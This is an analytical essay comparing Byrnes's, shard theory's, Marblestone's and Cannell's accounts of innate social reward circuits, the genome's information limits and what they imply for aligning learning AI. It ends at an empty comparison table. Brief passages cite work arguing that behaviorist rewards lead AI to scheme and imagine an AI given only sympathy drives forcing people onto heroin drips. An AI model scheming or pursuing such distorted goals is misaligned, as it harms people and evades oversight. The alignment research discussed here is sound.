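If your rival Carl stubs his toe, the same signals fire up to the gate. But Carl's setting is negative, so you find his pain rewarding and learn to enjoy hearing about his mishaps. If he notices you smirking and glares at you, his displeasure is now directed at you, and any enjoyment you get from it is called Provocation Reward.

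Now suppose Nadia is abroad, and a mutual acquaintance mentions how much Nadia admires your cooking. You can't see or hear her, but a predictor trained when she was present triggers the reflex when you think of her. You imagine her being pleased with you, and that is rewarding. Cooking for friends becomes more appealing, and so does thinking of yourself as a good cook. If you had never found out or guessed what she thought, her admiration wouldn't have triggered the reflex, because the circuit responds only to how people seem to feel.

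The numbers below are invented.

| Event | Stakes | Side | Apparent feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia stubs her toe | 0.8 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Carl stubs his toe | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| You hear that Nadia admires your cooking | 0.6 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The same mechanism could explain the drunken text. The next morning, the sender imagines the other person reading it and wincing, and this produces a negative Approval Reward without requiring an innate circuit that recognises text messages.

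The lost boy in the station is harder to explain. His crying would activate the woman's concept of distress, but the circuit must also classify him as a friend. If strangers start at zero, the formula gives no reward. Byrnes attributes this classification mostly to other instincts that he has not worked out, though he suggests that people who bring good things, including food, move towards "friend". If the woman sees the boy as a friend because of children she already liked, some of the learning that shard theory describes is still needed. In Byrnes's account, that learning would determine whom she cares about, while an innate circuit would make their feelings matter to her.

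Sympathy Reward is also easy to escape. People can look away, focus on something other than the sufferer's face, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or unimportant, or persuade themselves that nothing is wrong. Byrnes thinks the puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. His answer includes anxiety, which holds attention on unpleasant things, and Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being seen as compassionate. This complicates the idea of genuine care, since the woman in the station may stay partly because she imagines an audience, even though she doesn't expect anyone to see her.

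### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the learner's outward behaviour and the state of the world. He coined the term, and explains in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that he took it from the school of psychology that studied visible behaviour and set aside thoughts and feelings. A video game score is one example. Byrnes says that non-behaviorist rewards, such as a reward for curiosity, are rare in reinforcement learning textbooks.

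By this definition, human social rewards are not behaviorist. Suppose an important person says something confusing to you, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment. You get a reward at that moment, although only your thoughts have changed. By contrast, the smile detector that Pope and Turner propose is behaviorist, because it responds to a face in view whatever the observer is thinking.

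Byrnes argues that some rewards can have lasting effects only if a predictor contributes to the reward itself. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, someone who saw one could close their eyes and feel better, and would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. But if a predictor contributes to the reward, the belief that a spider is nearby can stay unpleasant. Similarly, Sympathy Reward can respond to the belief that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes thinks people unlearn desires that stop predicting reward, so a lasting concern for distant friends needs a reward that continues when they are out of sight.

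A behaviorist punishment for stealing can only follow a theft that someone or something detects. Approval Reward can also make an undetected theft unpleasant, if the thief imagines a friend finding out. Byrnes thinks this discourages people from stealing even when they are certain nobody will know, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may still feel nervous. He expects the effect to be small, and gives reasons why people might still break rules when they are confident of getting away with it.

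### Marblestone's many training signals

Marblestone reached a similar view from a different starting point. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had built many specific training signals into the brain, each teaching part of the cortex something the animal needed to learn. His essay in Asterisk combines this idea with Byrnes's two subsystems. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected what to train for. Rewards for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards for things like play and exploration.

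Byrnes mainly wants to know which circuits make people care about one another, while Marblestone is more interested in how brains learn so much from so little experience. Marblestone suggests that different signals train different brain areas and switch on at different stages of development, like a curriculum. Some of these signals would train perception rather than motives. He cites a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a simple detector for one thing making another move. The infant uses it to learn to recognise hands, and then learns where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to follow hands.

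Marblestone's best evidence that rewards can depend on learned content comes from songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, respond to how closely each note matches the memorized song. These error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. No gene could have specified that song, so the training signal must depend on something the bird has learned. This supports the idea that rewards can draw on memory, but it isn't evidence for a circuit that detects other people's feelings.

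### What the neuroscience supports

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the paper goes on. He regards the innate detectors and learned predictors as rock-solid. He feels "pretty good" about his accounts of how attention and learning rate are controlled and how people read others' feelings. He calls the compassion and spite circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Much of this ranking seems fair. The superior colliculus is an innate visual system, and researchers have linked groups of cells in the mouse hypothalamus to loneliness and mating. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the human brainstem, is a plausible source of the brief jumps in arousal because it can raise and lower its activity within half a second. But nobody has identified the gate or the friend-or-enemy cells in people. Byrnes guesses that the social attention reflex is somewhere in the hypothalamus,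 and he lists several possible sites for the concept finder but says he doesn't know where it is. The circuit is consistent with rats freeing trapped companions, but he notes that simpler mechanisms could also explain this behavior, such as an innate liking for the sound of a happy squeak.

His revisions also show how little the evidence constrains the details. In May 2026 he rewrote the central sections of the paper, partly because one of his examples confused him when he reread it. He proposes looking for the reflex by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying those targets one by one. Marblestone, who calls the theory very speculative, thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and years of work.

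### Objections and replies

One reader doubted that the predictors could be selective enough. When a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dark basement, the person is thinking about both the spider and the bike, so the reader asked why people don't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes first replied that attention shifts about ten times a second and would mostly be on the spider when the learning happens. When pressed, he accepted that the person does become slightly wary of exercise bikes, though probably too slightly to notice. The wariness would grow if the same thing happened with five different bikes, and fade if later bikes were harmless.

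Another reader thought that the idea "she's happy" had too little in common with feeling happy, and suggested that people have innate responses to facial expressions instead. Byrnes answered that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also thinks the two need only overlap, as the ideas "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. The point about blindness is good reason to doubt that faces are essential, but it doesn't rule out innate responses to tone of voice.

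The same reader asked why people don't convince themselves that their friends are happy, if believing it is rewarding. Byrnes replied that beliefs come mainly from prediction, so people can't choose them freely, although they do sometimes deceive themselves. He also thinks that wishing to believe Sally is happy doesn't overlap in the right way with actually believing it. He declined to explain why because he doesn't want to discuss the relevant brain algorithms publicly, so outsiders can't assess that part of his answer.

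Approval Reward gives people a reason to follow the norms their friends like. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history. But a reader also objected that Approval Reward doesn't obviously explain why anyone started punishing rule-breakers. If nobody had ever punished dishonesty, punishing it wouldn't show others that you valued honesty, so you wouldn't expect their approval for doing it. Sympathy for victims could explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, for example by mocking each other's clothes.

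Byrnes proposed that punishment began with ordinary conflicts. In his example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry at her. After watching many such quarrels, everyone learns that a person who is angry at someone usually dislikes what they are doing. Later, Carol wants to impress Doris, who loves baggy jeans. If Carol mocks Ella for wearing skinny jeans, Doris will infer that Carol shares her taste, and Carol finds that prospect rewarding.

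The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how the friend-or-enemy setting changes. Byrnes has not worked out the mechanism that turns Beth into an enemy, so his account of punishment depends on the same unexplained setting as his account of sympathy for a stranger's child.

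## What a genome can specify in a brain that learns

Byrnes proposes reflexes, gates and trained predictors because he thinks genes can't refer directly to anything a person learns. Turner agrees, and calls this obstacle "information inaccessibility" in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), which cites Byrnes's work on symbol grounding. But Turner concludes that innate rewards must be fairly simple, while Byrnes concludes that evolution found particular ways around the obstacle.

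### A fear of death

Turner compares genes to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The trained AI will probably have some concept of a tree. Before training, though, the engineers can't tell which parts of the network will represent it, so they can't write code that counts the trees the AI believes in. His argument about people runs as follows:

1. People learn the concept of death during their lives, as part of a world model that is probably in the cortex.
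2. The cortex probably starts out locally random, so nobody could predict which neurons will represent death in a given person.
3. To make people afraid of death directly, genes would have to specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, stays quiet otherwise, and triggers fear.
4. Genes can't wire a circuit to neurons in an unpredictable place, and a circuit that searches the finished brain for the concept seems intractable.
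5. Therefore genes can't directly make people afraid of death.

Turner extends the conclusion to thoughts about family, status, cheating and sunk costs. He exempts the senses because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces and attach a reward to it.

Premise 4 would fail if concepts formed in the same relative position in everyone. For example, shape detectors might always develop in a fixed position relative to edge detectors, and the concept of a person in a fixed position relative to both. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual position would miss their concept of a person, yet blind people still care about others. One commenter wasn't convinced, because neuroscientists know so little about how the brain's layout relates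 to what it computes. Turner's example suggests that people can come to care about others without such a circuit, but it is weaker evidence that sighted people don't have one.

Turner sums up the options in a trilemma, of which at least one part must be true:

1. Information inaccessibility is a problem that AI alignment can somehow overcome, and the genome overcame it.
2. The genome overcomes it in some way that people can't replicate for AI alignment.
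3. The genome can't directly address the vast majority of interesting human mental events, concepts and properties.

He argues for the last. The options can overlap, since genes might reach a handful of concepts and miss the rest.

Turner first gave about a 4% chance that genes reach several interesting mental events, and raised it to 8% after talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's work from the 1950s. Lehrman pointed out that pecking in newly hatched chicks, which looks innate, develops out of movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a neural network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. If genes could do something similar with what a child learns about people, the location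 of that learning in the brain would be roughly predictable. Turner says it isn't clear that they can, but it seems possible.

### What the size of the genome shows

Another argument for learning is that the human genome is too small to list every connection in the cortex. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so each pair holds 2 bits and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In the discussion of Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of shard theory by an evolutionary psychologist, Byrnes contrasts some 25,000 genes with about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than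 the genome can hold. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome has room to list every possible connection among them many times over.

One participant in that discussion, apparently Pope, concluded from the genome's 3 billion base pairs that most of the brain must be learned from scratch. Another, apparently Turner, replied that this doesn't follow, because a program of a few gigabytes can produce much more than a few gigabytes of meaningful structure. The genome's size limits only the structure's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it.

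Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours. The rule takes one sentence to state, but with 10 billion neurons it produces 40 billion connections. Picking one neuron out of 10 billion takes log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits, so listing where every connection goes would take about 1.3 trillion bits, over 200 times the capacity of the genome.

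So the genome is too small to specify the cortex's connections one by one. Any detail that doesn't compress into 6 billion bits must come from experience or chance. But the figures don't establish which abilities people have to learn, or rule out an innate fear of death. If the neuron for death were always in the same place, 33 bits would be enough to record its address. Turner's argument therefore depends on the address being unpredictable and has little to do with the genome's size.

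Miller adds that the genome can leave out anything the environment reliably supplies, a point he credits to Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. Every child encounters solid objects and gravity, so genes don't need to encode all of intuitive physics. He compares this to the lungs, which need oxygen to grow properly but don't learn their structure from the air.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

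Shuvaev and colleagues, who include the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, tested how much ability a small genome can carry. They call the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the genomic bottleneck. In their experiments, a large neural network performs a task, and a much smaller "genomic" network generates the large one's connections. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The aim is to find a genome G that minimizes

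J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

Here E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ is the weight given to size. In practice, the researchers fixed the genome's size and minimized the error. They trained the large network for a while, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connections, and rebuilt the large network from the genomic one. They repeated this cycle 500 times in the image tasks.

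| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task. Shuffling the generated connections in the digit network left it scoring no better than guessing, so the specific wiring mattered. With about 3,500-fold compression, a network for the video game BeamRider played almost as well as the original.

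These results show that a short description can specify a working skill, which removes one reason for thinking that the cortex must start out empty. But the human cortex would need at least 100,000-fold compression, far more than these results achieved. The method also copies what each network has learned back into its genome, which biological evolution can't do. Turner's problem doesn't arise here, because the ten output neurons for the ten digits have fixed labels from the start, so the genomic network always has their addresses. A direct test of the problem would have to attach a reward to a concept that the large network learns later and stores in an unpredictable place.

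The researchers also reused parts of the photograph network to learn house numbers. Generating its first two layers from the genome sped up learning, but generating its last two slowed it compared with a random start. The early layers seem to contain general visual features, and the late ones are specific to the original task. If brains are similar, innate wiring should help most near the senses, where Turner already allows for it.

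Some later work leaves more to learning. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) had a small network generate only the links between the modules of a memory network, and trained the memory network's output connections in the ordinary way. The number of trained parameters stayed nearly constant as the memory task got longer, whereas it grew in proportion to the task's length when the links were trained directly. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) adds the requirement that a compact set of rules produce a working network at several ages, not only at maturity.

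*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell type connectivity* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that is harder to reconcile with premise 2. They used simulated evolution to set only the probability that one type of neuron connects to another nearby. The individual connections were random, yet the networks had some innate ability to control movement. So a locally random network can have useful abilities before it learns anything. Turner says in a footnote that his conclusion could hold even if the cortex doesn't learn from scratch, but he would then need another reason to think the addresses are unpredictable.

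### Finding a concept by examples

A commenter on Turner's essay argued that a genome could pick out a learned concept without specifying its location in the brain. In the commenter's deliberately crude example, genes encode a few pictures of trees. Once the brain has matured, a search finds whichever neuron responds most strongly to the pictures and connects it to a reward. The pictures only have to distinguish trees from the brain's other concepts, not define exactly what counts as a tree. In the ideal case this takes very little information, since 33 yes-or-no tests that each ruled out half the candidates would single out one neuron in 10 billion. To identify the concept of death, the commenter suggested using clues like these: it follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to affect anything.

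Turner grants that this could work in theory but expects it to fail in practice, as he does with many AI alignment ideas that nobody can immediately refute. He also points out that many of the clues are inaccessible in the same way, since a circuit that looks for whatever follows serious illness must first find the concept of illness. Another reply was that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, whereas a hardwired aversion should appear as soon as they understand what death is. The commenter conceded that fear of death could grow out of other fears, and expected only a few things to be hardwired in any case.

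The objection is strong for concepts that coincide with something an innate circuit can detect. A visible face produces a signal from the eyes in a predictable place, and that signal can mark the moment as an example of the concept. But no known bodily signal occurs when, and only when, someone thinks about death.

### Whether evolution has to scan the brain

Turner says it seems intractable for the genome to "scan" a brain for the concept of death. Miller answers that the genome never has to scan anything. Genetic variants build slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that work better spread. Evolution produced the spine and the retina without anything scanning the finished structure to write its design back into the genome. Miller suspects that Turner is mistaking his own failure to imagine how genes could do this for a limit on what they can do.

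One reader replied that Miller had treated a claim about development as one about evolution. Evolution can favour people who avoid dying, but that doesn't explain what the favoured genes do in a growing brain. For the blink reflex, they seem to specify a recipe for a particular circuit in the brainstem. Babies are born with that reflex but not with a fear of death in the abstract, so any genetic recipe for the fear must depend on what they learn.

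Turner told Miller that evolution did shape people to be afraid when death seems likely, and to care more about their own group. He denied only that genes can specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death. Miller found this somewhat helpful, but said that he and Turner were approaching the issue differently.

They still disagreed about how much evolution's successes prove. Miller argued that animals reliably respond to predators, mates and kin, so the details of brain development can't constrain evolution much. Turner imagined a frog that has learned to predict a deadly undercurrent that gives no sign its senses could detect. Evolution might be unable to make the frog avoid the undercurrent, and biologists would probably never notice this failure, because they study the adaptations that exist.

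The spine is a poor comparison, because no cell in a growing spine has to find something that the animal learned. Antibodies, which Miller also mentions, are a better comparison. The immune system makes them partly at random and multiplies the ones that bind to an invader. Genes specify this matching process, so they don't need to describe each germ in advance. This supports Miller's view that evolution can cope with unpredictable content, although by the kind of indirect route that Turner's argument permits.

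### Learned predictors and older circuits

Byrnes agrees that genes can't wire the particular neurons that represent death to the hypothalamus, so any innate fear of death would have to work through a learning algorithm, such as his learned predictors. In his proposal, genes specify where a predictor is and which signal trains it, and learning selects its inputs. This is close to finding a concept by examples, with each innate signal marking one example.

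Turner and Pope could fairly reply that the training signal was accessible all along, so nothing has overcome information inaccessibility. Their reply also shows that predictors can learn only where such a signal exists. A flinch can train a predictor for spiders, and a person's own pleasure can train one for the idea of pleasure. Nobody has experienced their own death, so there is no equivalent signal for it. Byrnes doesn't think people are hardwired to fear death in the first place.

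Jacob Cannell, who argues that nearly all significant mental abilities are learned, calls a similar idea proxy matching. A crude innate circuit overlaps with a learned concept early in life and helps the brain find that concept. This might explain jealousy, which Pope and Turner leave open. Innate cues could first establish whom a person desires, and signals such as gaze, smiles and touch could then help the brain pick out the idea that the desired person is attracted to somebody else. This explanation is untested, and the mechanism would work reliably only in a fairly normal environment.

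A later review of Turner's essay, apparently by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, calls it influential but somewhat confused. The reviewer mainly argues that evolution built elaborate systems for controlling the body long before there was a cortex, then connected the newer parts of the brain to those systems through signals from inside the body. Because the cortex learns to predict these signals, many of its concepts are connected to the old circuits from the start. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off a bodily fear response.

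Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knows that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The example of the armed person doesn't answer his question, since an adult could have learned that connection. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) supports part of the objection. It describes how the cortex influences behaviour through older motor centres below it, many of which remain essential. But this concerns the control of movement, and doesn't show that the older circuits can identify what a person is thinking about.

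### Two conclusions from one premise

If the argument is right, genes can affect people's attitudes to learned concepts only indirectly. They can reward sensory or bodily signals, train predictors on those signals, or adjust how and when the brain learns. The argument doesn't determine how elaborate the innate machinery is.

Turner calls information inaccessibility strong evidence that it is relatively simple. To conclude from this that simple rewards are enough to produce human values, he also has to assume that roundabout devices are rare or unimportant. His own estimate on this point rose tenfold between 2022 and 2024. In reply to a comment about the older control systems, he also admitted that it is hard to judge what is simple without knowing what evolution had to build on.

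Byrnes needs a different extra premise, that people have innate social reactions to what others seem to feel. If they do, some evolved mechanism must connect those reactions to learned ideas. But if people learn all such reactions from food, warmth and smiles, there may be nothing for the mechanism to explain. Information inaccessibility limits how an innate social reaction could work, but it doesn't show that people have any.

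The argument therefore supports the weaker half of each inference. Turner can rule out a circuit in the woman at the station that responds directly to her concept of a lost child. Byrnes can say that any innate concern for the boy needs something like a predictor to connect it to her thoughts. Neither can conclude from the argument alone whether smile detectors are enough. Turner's word "simple" doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because he explains in a footnote that he means simple compared with a hardwired detector for high status, and the circuit Byrnes proposes might well qualify.

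## Whether the disagreement over crude and specific reward is about words

Pope and Turner's September 2022 essay traces human values to "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry". Byrnes proposes an innate circuit that reacts to what a friend seems to feel, which sounds like the opposite of crude. In the comments on Miller's critique, he wrote that he wasn't sure why the phrase included the word "crude". He thinks the innate circuitry is complex in its own way, though much less so than the things people learn to want.

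### What the two sides said to each other

Byrnes mainly objected to the word "values", which he would replace with "desires". He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and he imagines listing 5,000 more such things, but nobody has a separate gene for liking each one. Genes that affect taste probably help explain why he likes the chocolate, and a first kiss by the river would have made him like the river a bit more. If this is what Pope and Turner mean by values, Byrnes agrees that people learn them. Miller had read the same sentence as close to a blank-slate view of human nature.

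In that discussion, one of shard theory's founders wrote that the theory inherits an enormous amount from Byrnes's picture of the brain, and that he knew of no neuroscience on which he and Byrnes disagreed. He said the two views differ mostly in emphasis, since shard theory deals more with how shards bargain and where biases come from. He also said Byrnes knew far more neuroscience than he did, so some of this agreement may be deference.

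A reader asked whether the September essay meant that evolution never built much machinery to influence values, or that a general learning algorithm comes with a set of evolved nudges, towards things like friendship and away from disgusting things. One of its authors said the second reading was correct. That answer fits either account, because a nudge towards friendship could be a smile detector or Byrnes's whole compassion and spite circuit.

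Byrnes also corrected a contrast that the AI researcher Lawrence Chan drew between the two models. Chan wrote that in shard theory, only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli can be innate, whereas Byrnes's Steering Subsystem contains complex drives such as disgust. Byrnes replied that he more or less endorses the claim Chan had assigned to shard theory. He then split disgust into three parts:

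- The reaction is a partly involuntary set of muscle movements, with the feelings that go with them. He thinks this is innate, and he has heard that there are two versions with different facial expressions.
- The concept is a learned idea that differs between cultures. English speakers use one word for both versions of the reaction.
- The triggers are the situations and beliefs that set off the reaction, such as hearing someone announce that they are about to lick their armpit. People learn most of these, although a foul taste can trigger disgust without any learning.

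So "disgust is innate" and "disgust is learned" can both be true. Chan added a link to the correction. Byrnes was less sure about obedience to authority, another of Chan's examples. A child could learn, without any special instinct, not to cross someone who hits back, but Byrnes suspects that some simple innate reactions also help create status hierarchies.

A detector can be both crude and specific, because "crude" describes how it works and "specific" describes what it is for. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes explains that the mouse's bird detector responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field. There is some evidence for a human face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Both detectors use a crude method for a specific purpose. When Marblestone proposes in Asterisk that evolution built many highly specific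 training signals, he is talking about purpose, so he doesn't contradict Pope and Turner's claim that the circuits are crude.

These exchanges resolve much of the apparent dispute. The remaining disagreement is easier to see if we separate three questions that the word "crude" conflates: how long a description of the reward function would be, what the function responds to, and how much adult values would change if the function were different.

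### How long the description is

In 2022 Byrnes guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program), and that describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. In a later exchange with a commenter, he put the reward function at dozens to hundreds of lines. He introduced the lower figure with "let's say" and didn't explain the change.

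The two figures may not reflect a change of mind, because the number of lines depends on which supporting mechanisms are counted. Byrnes's compassion and spite circuit fits on one line, as stakes times side times apparent feeling. But that line relies on a social attention reflex, a trained predictor and an unexplained way of sorting people into friends and enemies. Writing those out would take many more lines.

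Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure, has a similar weakness. For any two programming languages A and B, the shortest descriptions of an object x satisfy

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the languages and not on x. For a description of a billion lines, c hardly matters. For a few hundred lines, it could be larger than the description itself.

The size of the genome doesn't help us choose between the estimates. At 50 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 100 lines come to 40,000 bits and 5,000 lines to 2 million. The genome can hold about 6 billion bits, so even the longer program would take up about a three-thousandth of it.

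Byrnes also once suggested that if someone ranked every innate human reaction by its importance for social feelings, the top two or three might reproduce most of what people notice about human social life, and another 500 might add only subtle details. He was open to this possibility, though he leaned towards doubting that any single grand theory would cover social emotions. If the ranking did look like this, two people could have the same list in mind and still disagree about whether to call the reward function simple or complicated.

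Everyone in these exchanges accepts that the innate part is much shorter than the learned part. The disagreement about how long the innate part is will be mostly about words until someone writes out a candidate reward function in an agreed notation.

### Whether thoughts can trigger the reward

Whether the reward function responds only to sensations or also to what a person is thinking is a factual question. In the comments on *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a reader suggested that genes could use rough innate proxies to access concepts such as being scammed. Turner replied that he got stuck whenever he tried to specify a proxy that would reliably connect to the concept of being cheated and explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

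The same reader then distinguished two ways a brain could use an innate detector, such as one that responds to smiling faces. The detector might trigger a reward directly, so that the brain learns whatever ideas help bring about more smiles. Or it might help the brain find its own learned idea of a happy person and connect that idea to an innate reaction. The idea could then set off the reaction with no face in view. The reader thought Pope and Turner were exploring direct reward, and expected real brains to use detectors in both ways.

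Pope and Turner's story about smiles and children describes something like direct reward, whereas Byrnes's account of sympathy depends on the connection to a learned idea. Yet a comment on Miller's critique, apparently by Pope, cites Byrnes's learned predictors with approval as a way for the genome to have "pointers" to parts of the learned world model. So at least one founder of shard theory accepts that the mechanism is possible, and the open issue is whether human kindness depends on it.

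The two possibilities make different predictions about lasting concern for people who are out of sight. If only sensations are innately rewarding or unpleasant, a man's distress about a sick friend abroad should weaken over the years unless something like tears or an empty house follows it. In Byrnes's account, the distress can continue as long as he believes his friend is suffering.

### How much adult values would change

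Byrnes uses chess to argue that a short reward function can matter a great deal. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After training, its learned evaluation of chess positions contained millions of bits of detail. If the programmers had flipped the sign of the reward, it would have learned very different preferences. Byrnes argues that, similarly, a newborn with a different innate reward function would grow up to want very different things.

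The temporal-difference rule shows why flipping the sign of the reward has such a large effect. If every reward r becomes −r and the learner keeps behaving the same way, every estimate V(s) becomes −V(s). In practice the program would also change its behaviour and start trying to get checkmated.

The commenter agreed about the flip but called it unrepresentative. He thought brains are much more robust to changes in their rewards than Byrnes thinks, though not infinitely so. Other edits to the chess reward support him to some extent. Doubling every reward would have doubled the estimates and left the program's preferred moves unchanged. With a draw worth 0.9, the program would still have avoided losing positions but would have stopped taking risks to win. These edits are about as short as the sign flip but have very different effects. The flip therefore shows that a small change can transform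 a learner's preferences, but not that a typical change would.

Part of this exchange was also about words. The commenter wrote that people have to learn most of their reward function, and Byrnes asked him to write down the algorithm that would learn it. Byrnes uses "reward function" to mean the thing that trains everything else, so the commenter may have meant the learned value function or learned desires. He argued that experience matters more than innate reward, and he thought that someone with complete control over a sociopath's experiences could give the sociopath much better values.

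He also argued that if a simple reward function can produce human values, many other simple functions probably can too. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the general form of this argument. Its reward function is simple, but most equally simple ones, such as a point for each captured pawn, would not produce a program that tries to win at chess.

The commenter, quoting a private chat, credited Turner with a related argument that evolution probably found the relevant circuits easily, so a designer wouldn't need much precision to get roughly reasonable results. Turner may have put it differently or added qualifications. The inference is weak as it stands, because evolution can find something precise if it has enough attempts and if rough early versions are already useful. Evolution has produced eyes many times, for example, but a lens of the wrong shape still gives a blurred image. Better evidence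 that little precision is needed would be if people's innate rewards varied widely and nearly everyone still came to care about others.

A comment apparently by Turner, in a discussion of Pope's ideas, is more direct. He asks the reader to imagine a second version of themselves who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. He thinks the two would mostly get along, and could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with bunnies and another with spiders. He therefore accepts that they would value different things, but claims the result would be tolerable. Byrnes's chess example is about how different the values would be, so both could be right.

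The swap is also mild, because it doesn't change how each person feels about other people. If the second person had instead grown up enjoying a friend's pain and disliking a friend's happiness, it would be much harder to see what bargain the two could strike, even though this change only reverses the sign of "side" in Byrnes's formula.

Byrnes thinks an artificial mind that learned as people do could go without some parts of the human reward function, but he expects leaving out others to be disastrous. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers which social rewards he would give such a mind, and he would leave out the enjoyment of enemies' suffering and the wish to provoke them. With Sympathy Reward alone, he thinks, it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because it would want people to feel pleasure and little else. Approval Reward would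 add pride in being honest and respect for what others prefer. He also warns that the same drives might not lead to the same behaviour without a human body, culture and childhood. Nobody has built such a mind, so these are all predictions.

### Cannell's generic drive

When Byrnes proposed a reward function with thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell said it sounded reasonable. But he thinks most human motivation comes from something generic, and that people learn mainly from curiosity and a drive for empowerment, which roughly means keeping many options open. He regards hunger, thirst, pain and sex as secondary signals that are soon satisfied and couldn't train a whole brain.

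Cannell describes empowerment as the mutual information between a learner's actions and the future state of the world, or how much its choices affect what happens next. When each action has only one possible outcome, the maximum is log₂ N bits, where N is the number of different outcomes the learner can bring about. Cannell applies this to a young cat and dog he has watched playing. With invented numbers, a cat that can reach eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. When the dog pins it down, it has one possible outcome and 0 bits. Cannell thinks the cat learned to run because being pinned leaves it so few options, so it doesn't need a separate instinct against being pinned.

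He explains the wish for status in the same way. Babies try to control whatever strongly affects their world, including the positions of their own limbs and what their parents believe and feel. He argues that a general learning signal can't distinguish limbs from parents' beliefs, so children learn to care about approval without a specific instinct for it.

Byrnes objects that nobody can calculate empowerment without knowing what lies ahead. Lock picks might give someone more options in a city but are extra weight on a remote mountain. A newborn knows very little about its future, yet newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't. Cannell replies that the estimate only has to use what the animal knows so far, and that the same drive would produce flapping in a bat's body and flailing in a human baby's. He adds that bats might also have some innate wiring for simple flapping,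 which means the comparison with bats can't be used to tell which of them is right.

Byrnes and Cannell described the status drive in similar words but disagreed about the facts. Byrnes proposed that people have something innate that makes them want status, which evolved because status tends to bring empowerment. He reports that Cannell mostly agreed, but in a reply printed in Byrnes's essay on Cannell, Cannell says that the status drive is not truly innate. Byrnes believes that evolution supplied particular drives whose combined effect resembles a search for empowerment, while Cannell believes that people have a general drive for empowerment.

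Byrnes and Cannell's argument about landscapes was only partly about words. Byrnes found it plausible that people have an innate liking for scenes that would have made good habitats, and Cannell didn't. Cannell was rejecting an innate detector for water and trees, which Byrnes also rejects. Byrnes had in mind a function of the visual input far too simple to recognise a tree. They still disagreed about whether any such function exists, because Cannell thinks curiosity explains what people like to look at. They also disagreed about whether a view of a river holds any new information for someone who has had it for three years.

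Cannell makes exceptions for kindness and anger. He says empathy has some innate basis but relies on a learned understanding of other minds. In a comment on Turner's essay about the genome, he applies his idea of proxy matching to empathy, describing innate circuits that respond to facial expression and tone of voice. He adds that the brain may estimate kinship from how much of the cortex it devotes to modelling a person, which would make people care more about those they know well. He is therefore close to Byrnes on whether thoughts can trigger innate reactions, though closer to shard theory on status. He also accepts that a capable learner could lack the circuitry for altruism, and expects that circuitry to be more fragile than curiosity.

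| | Pope and Turner | Byrnes | Cannell |
|---|---|---|---|
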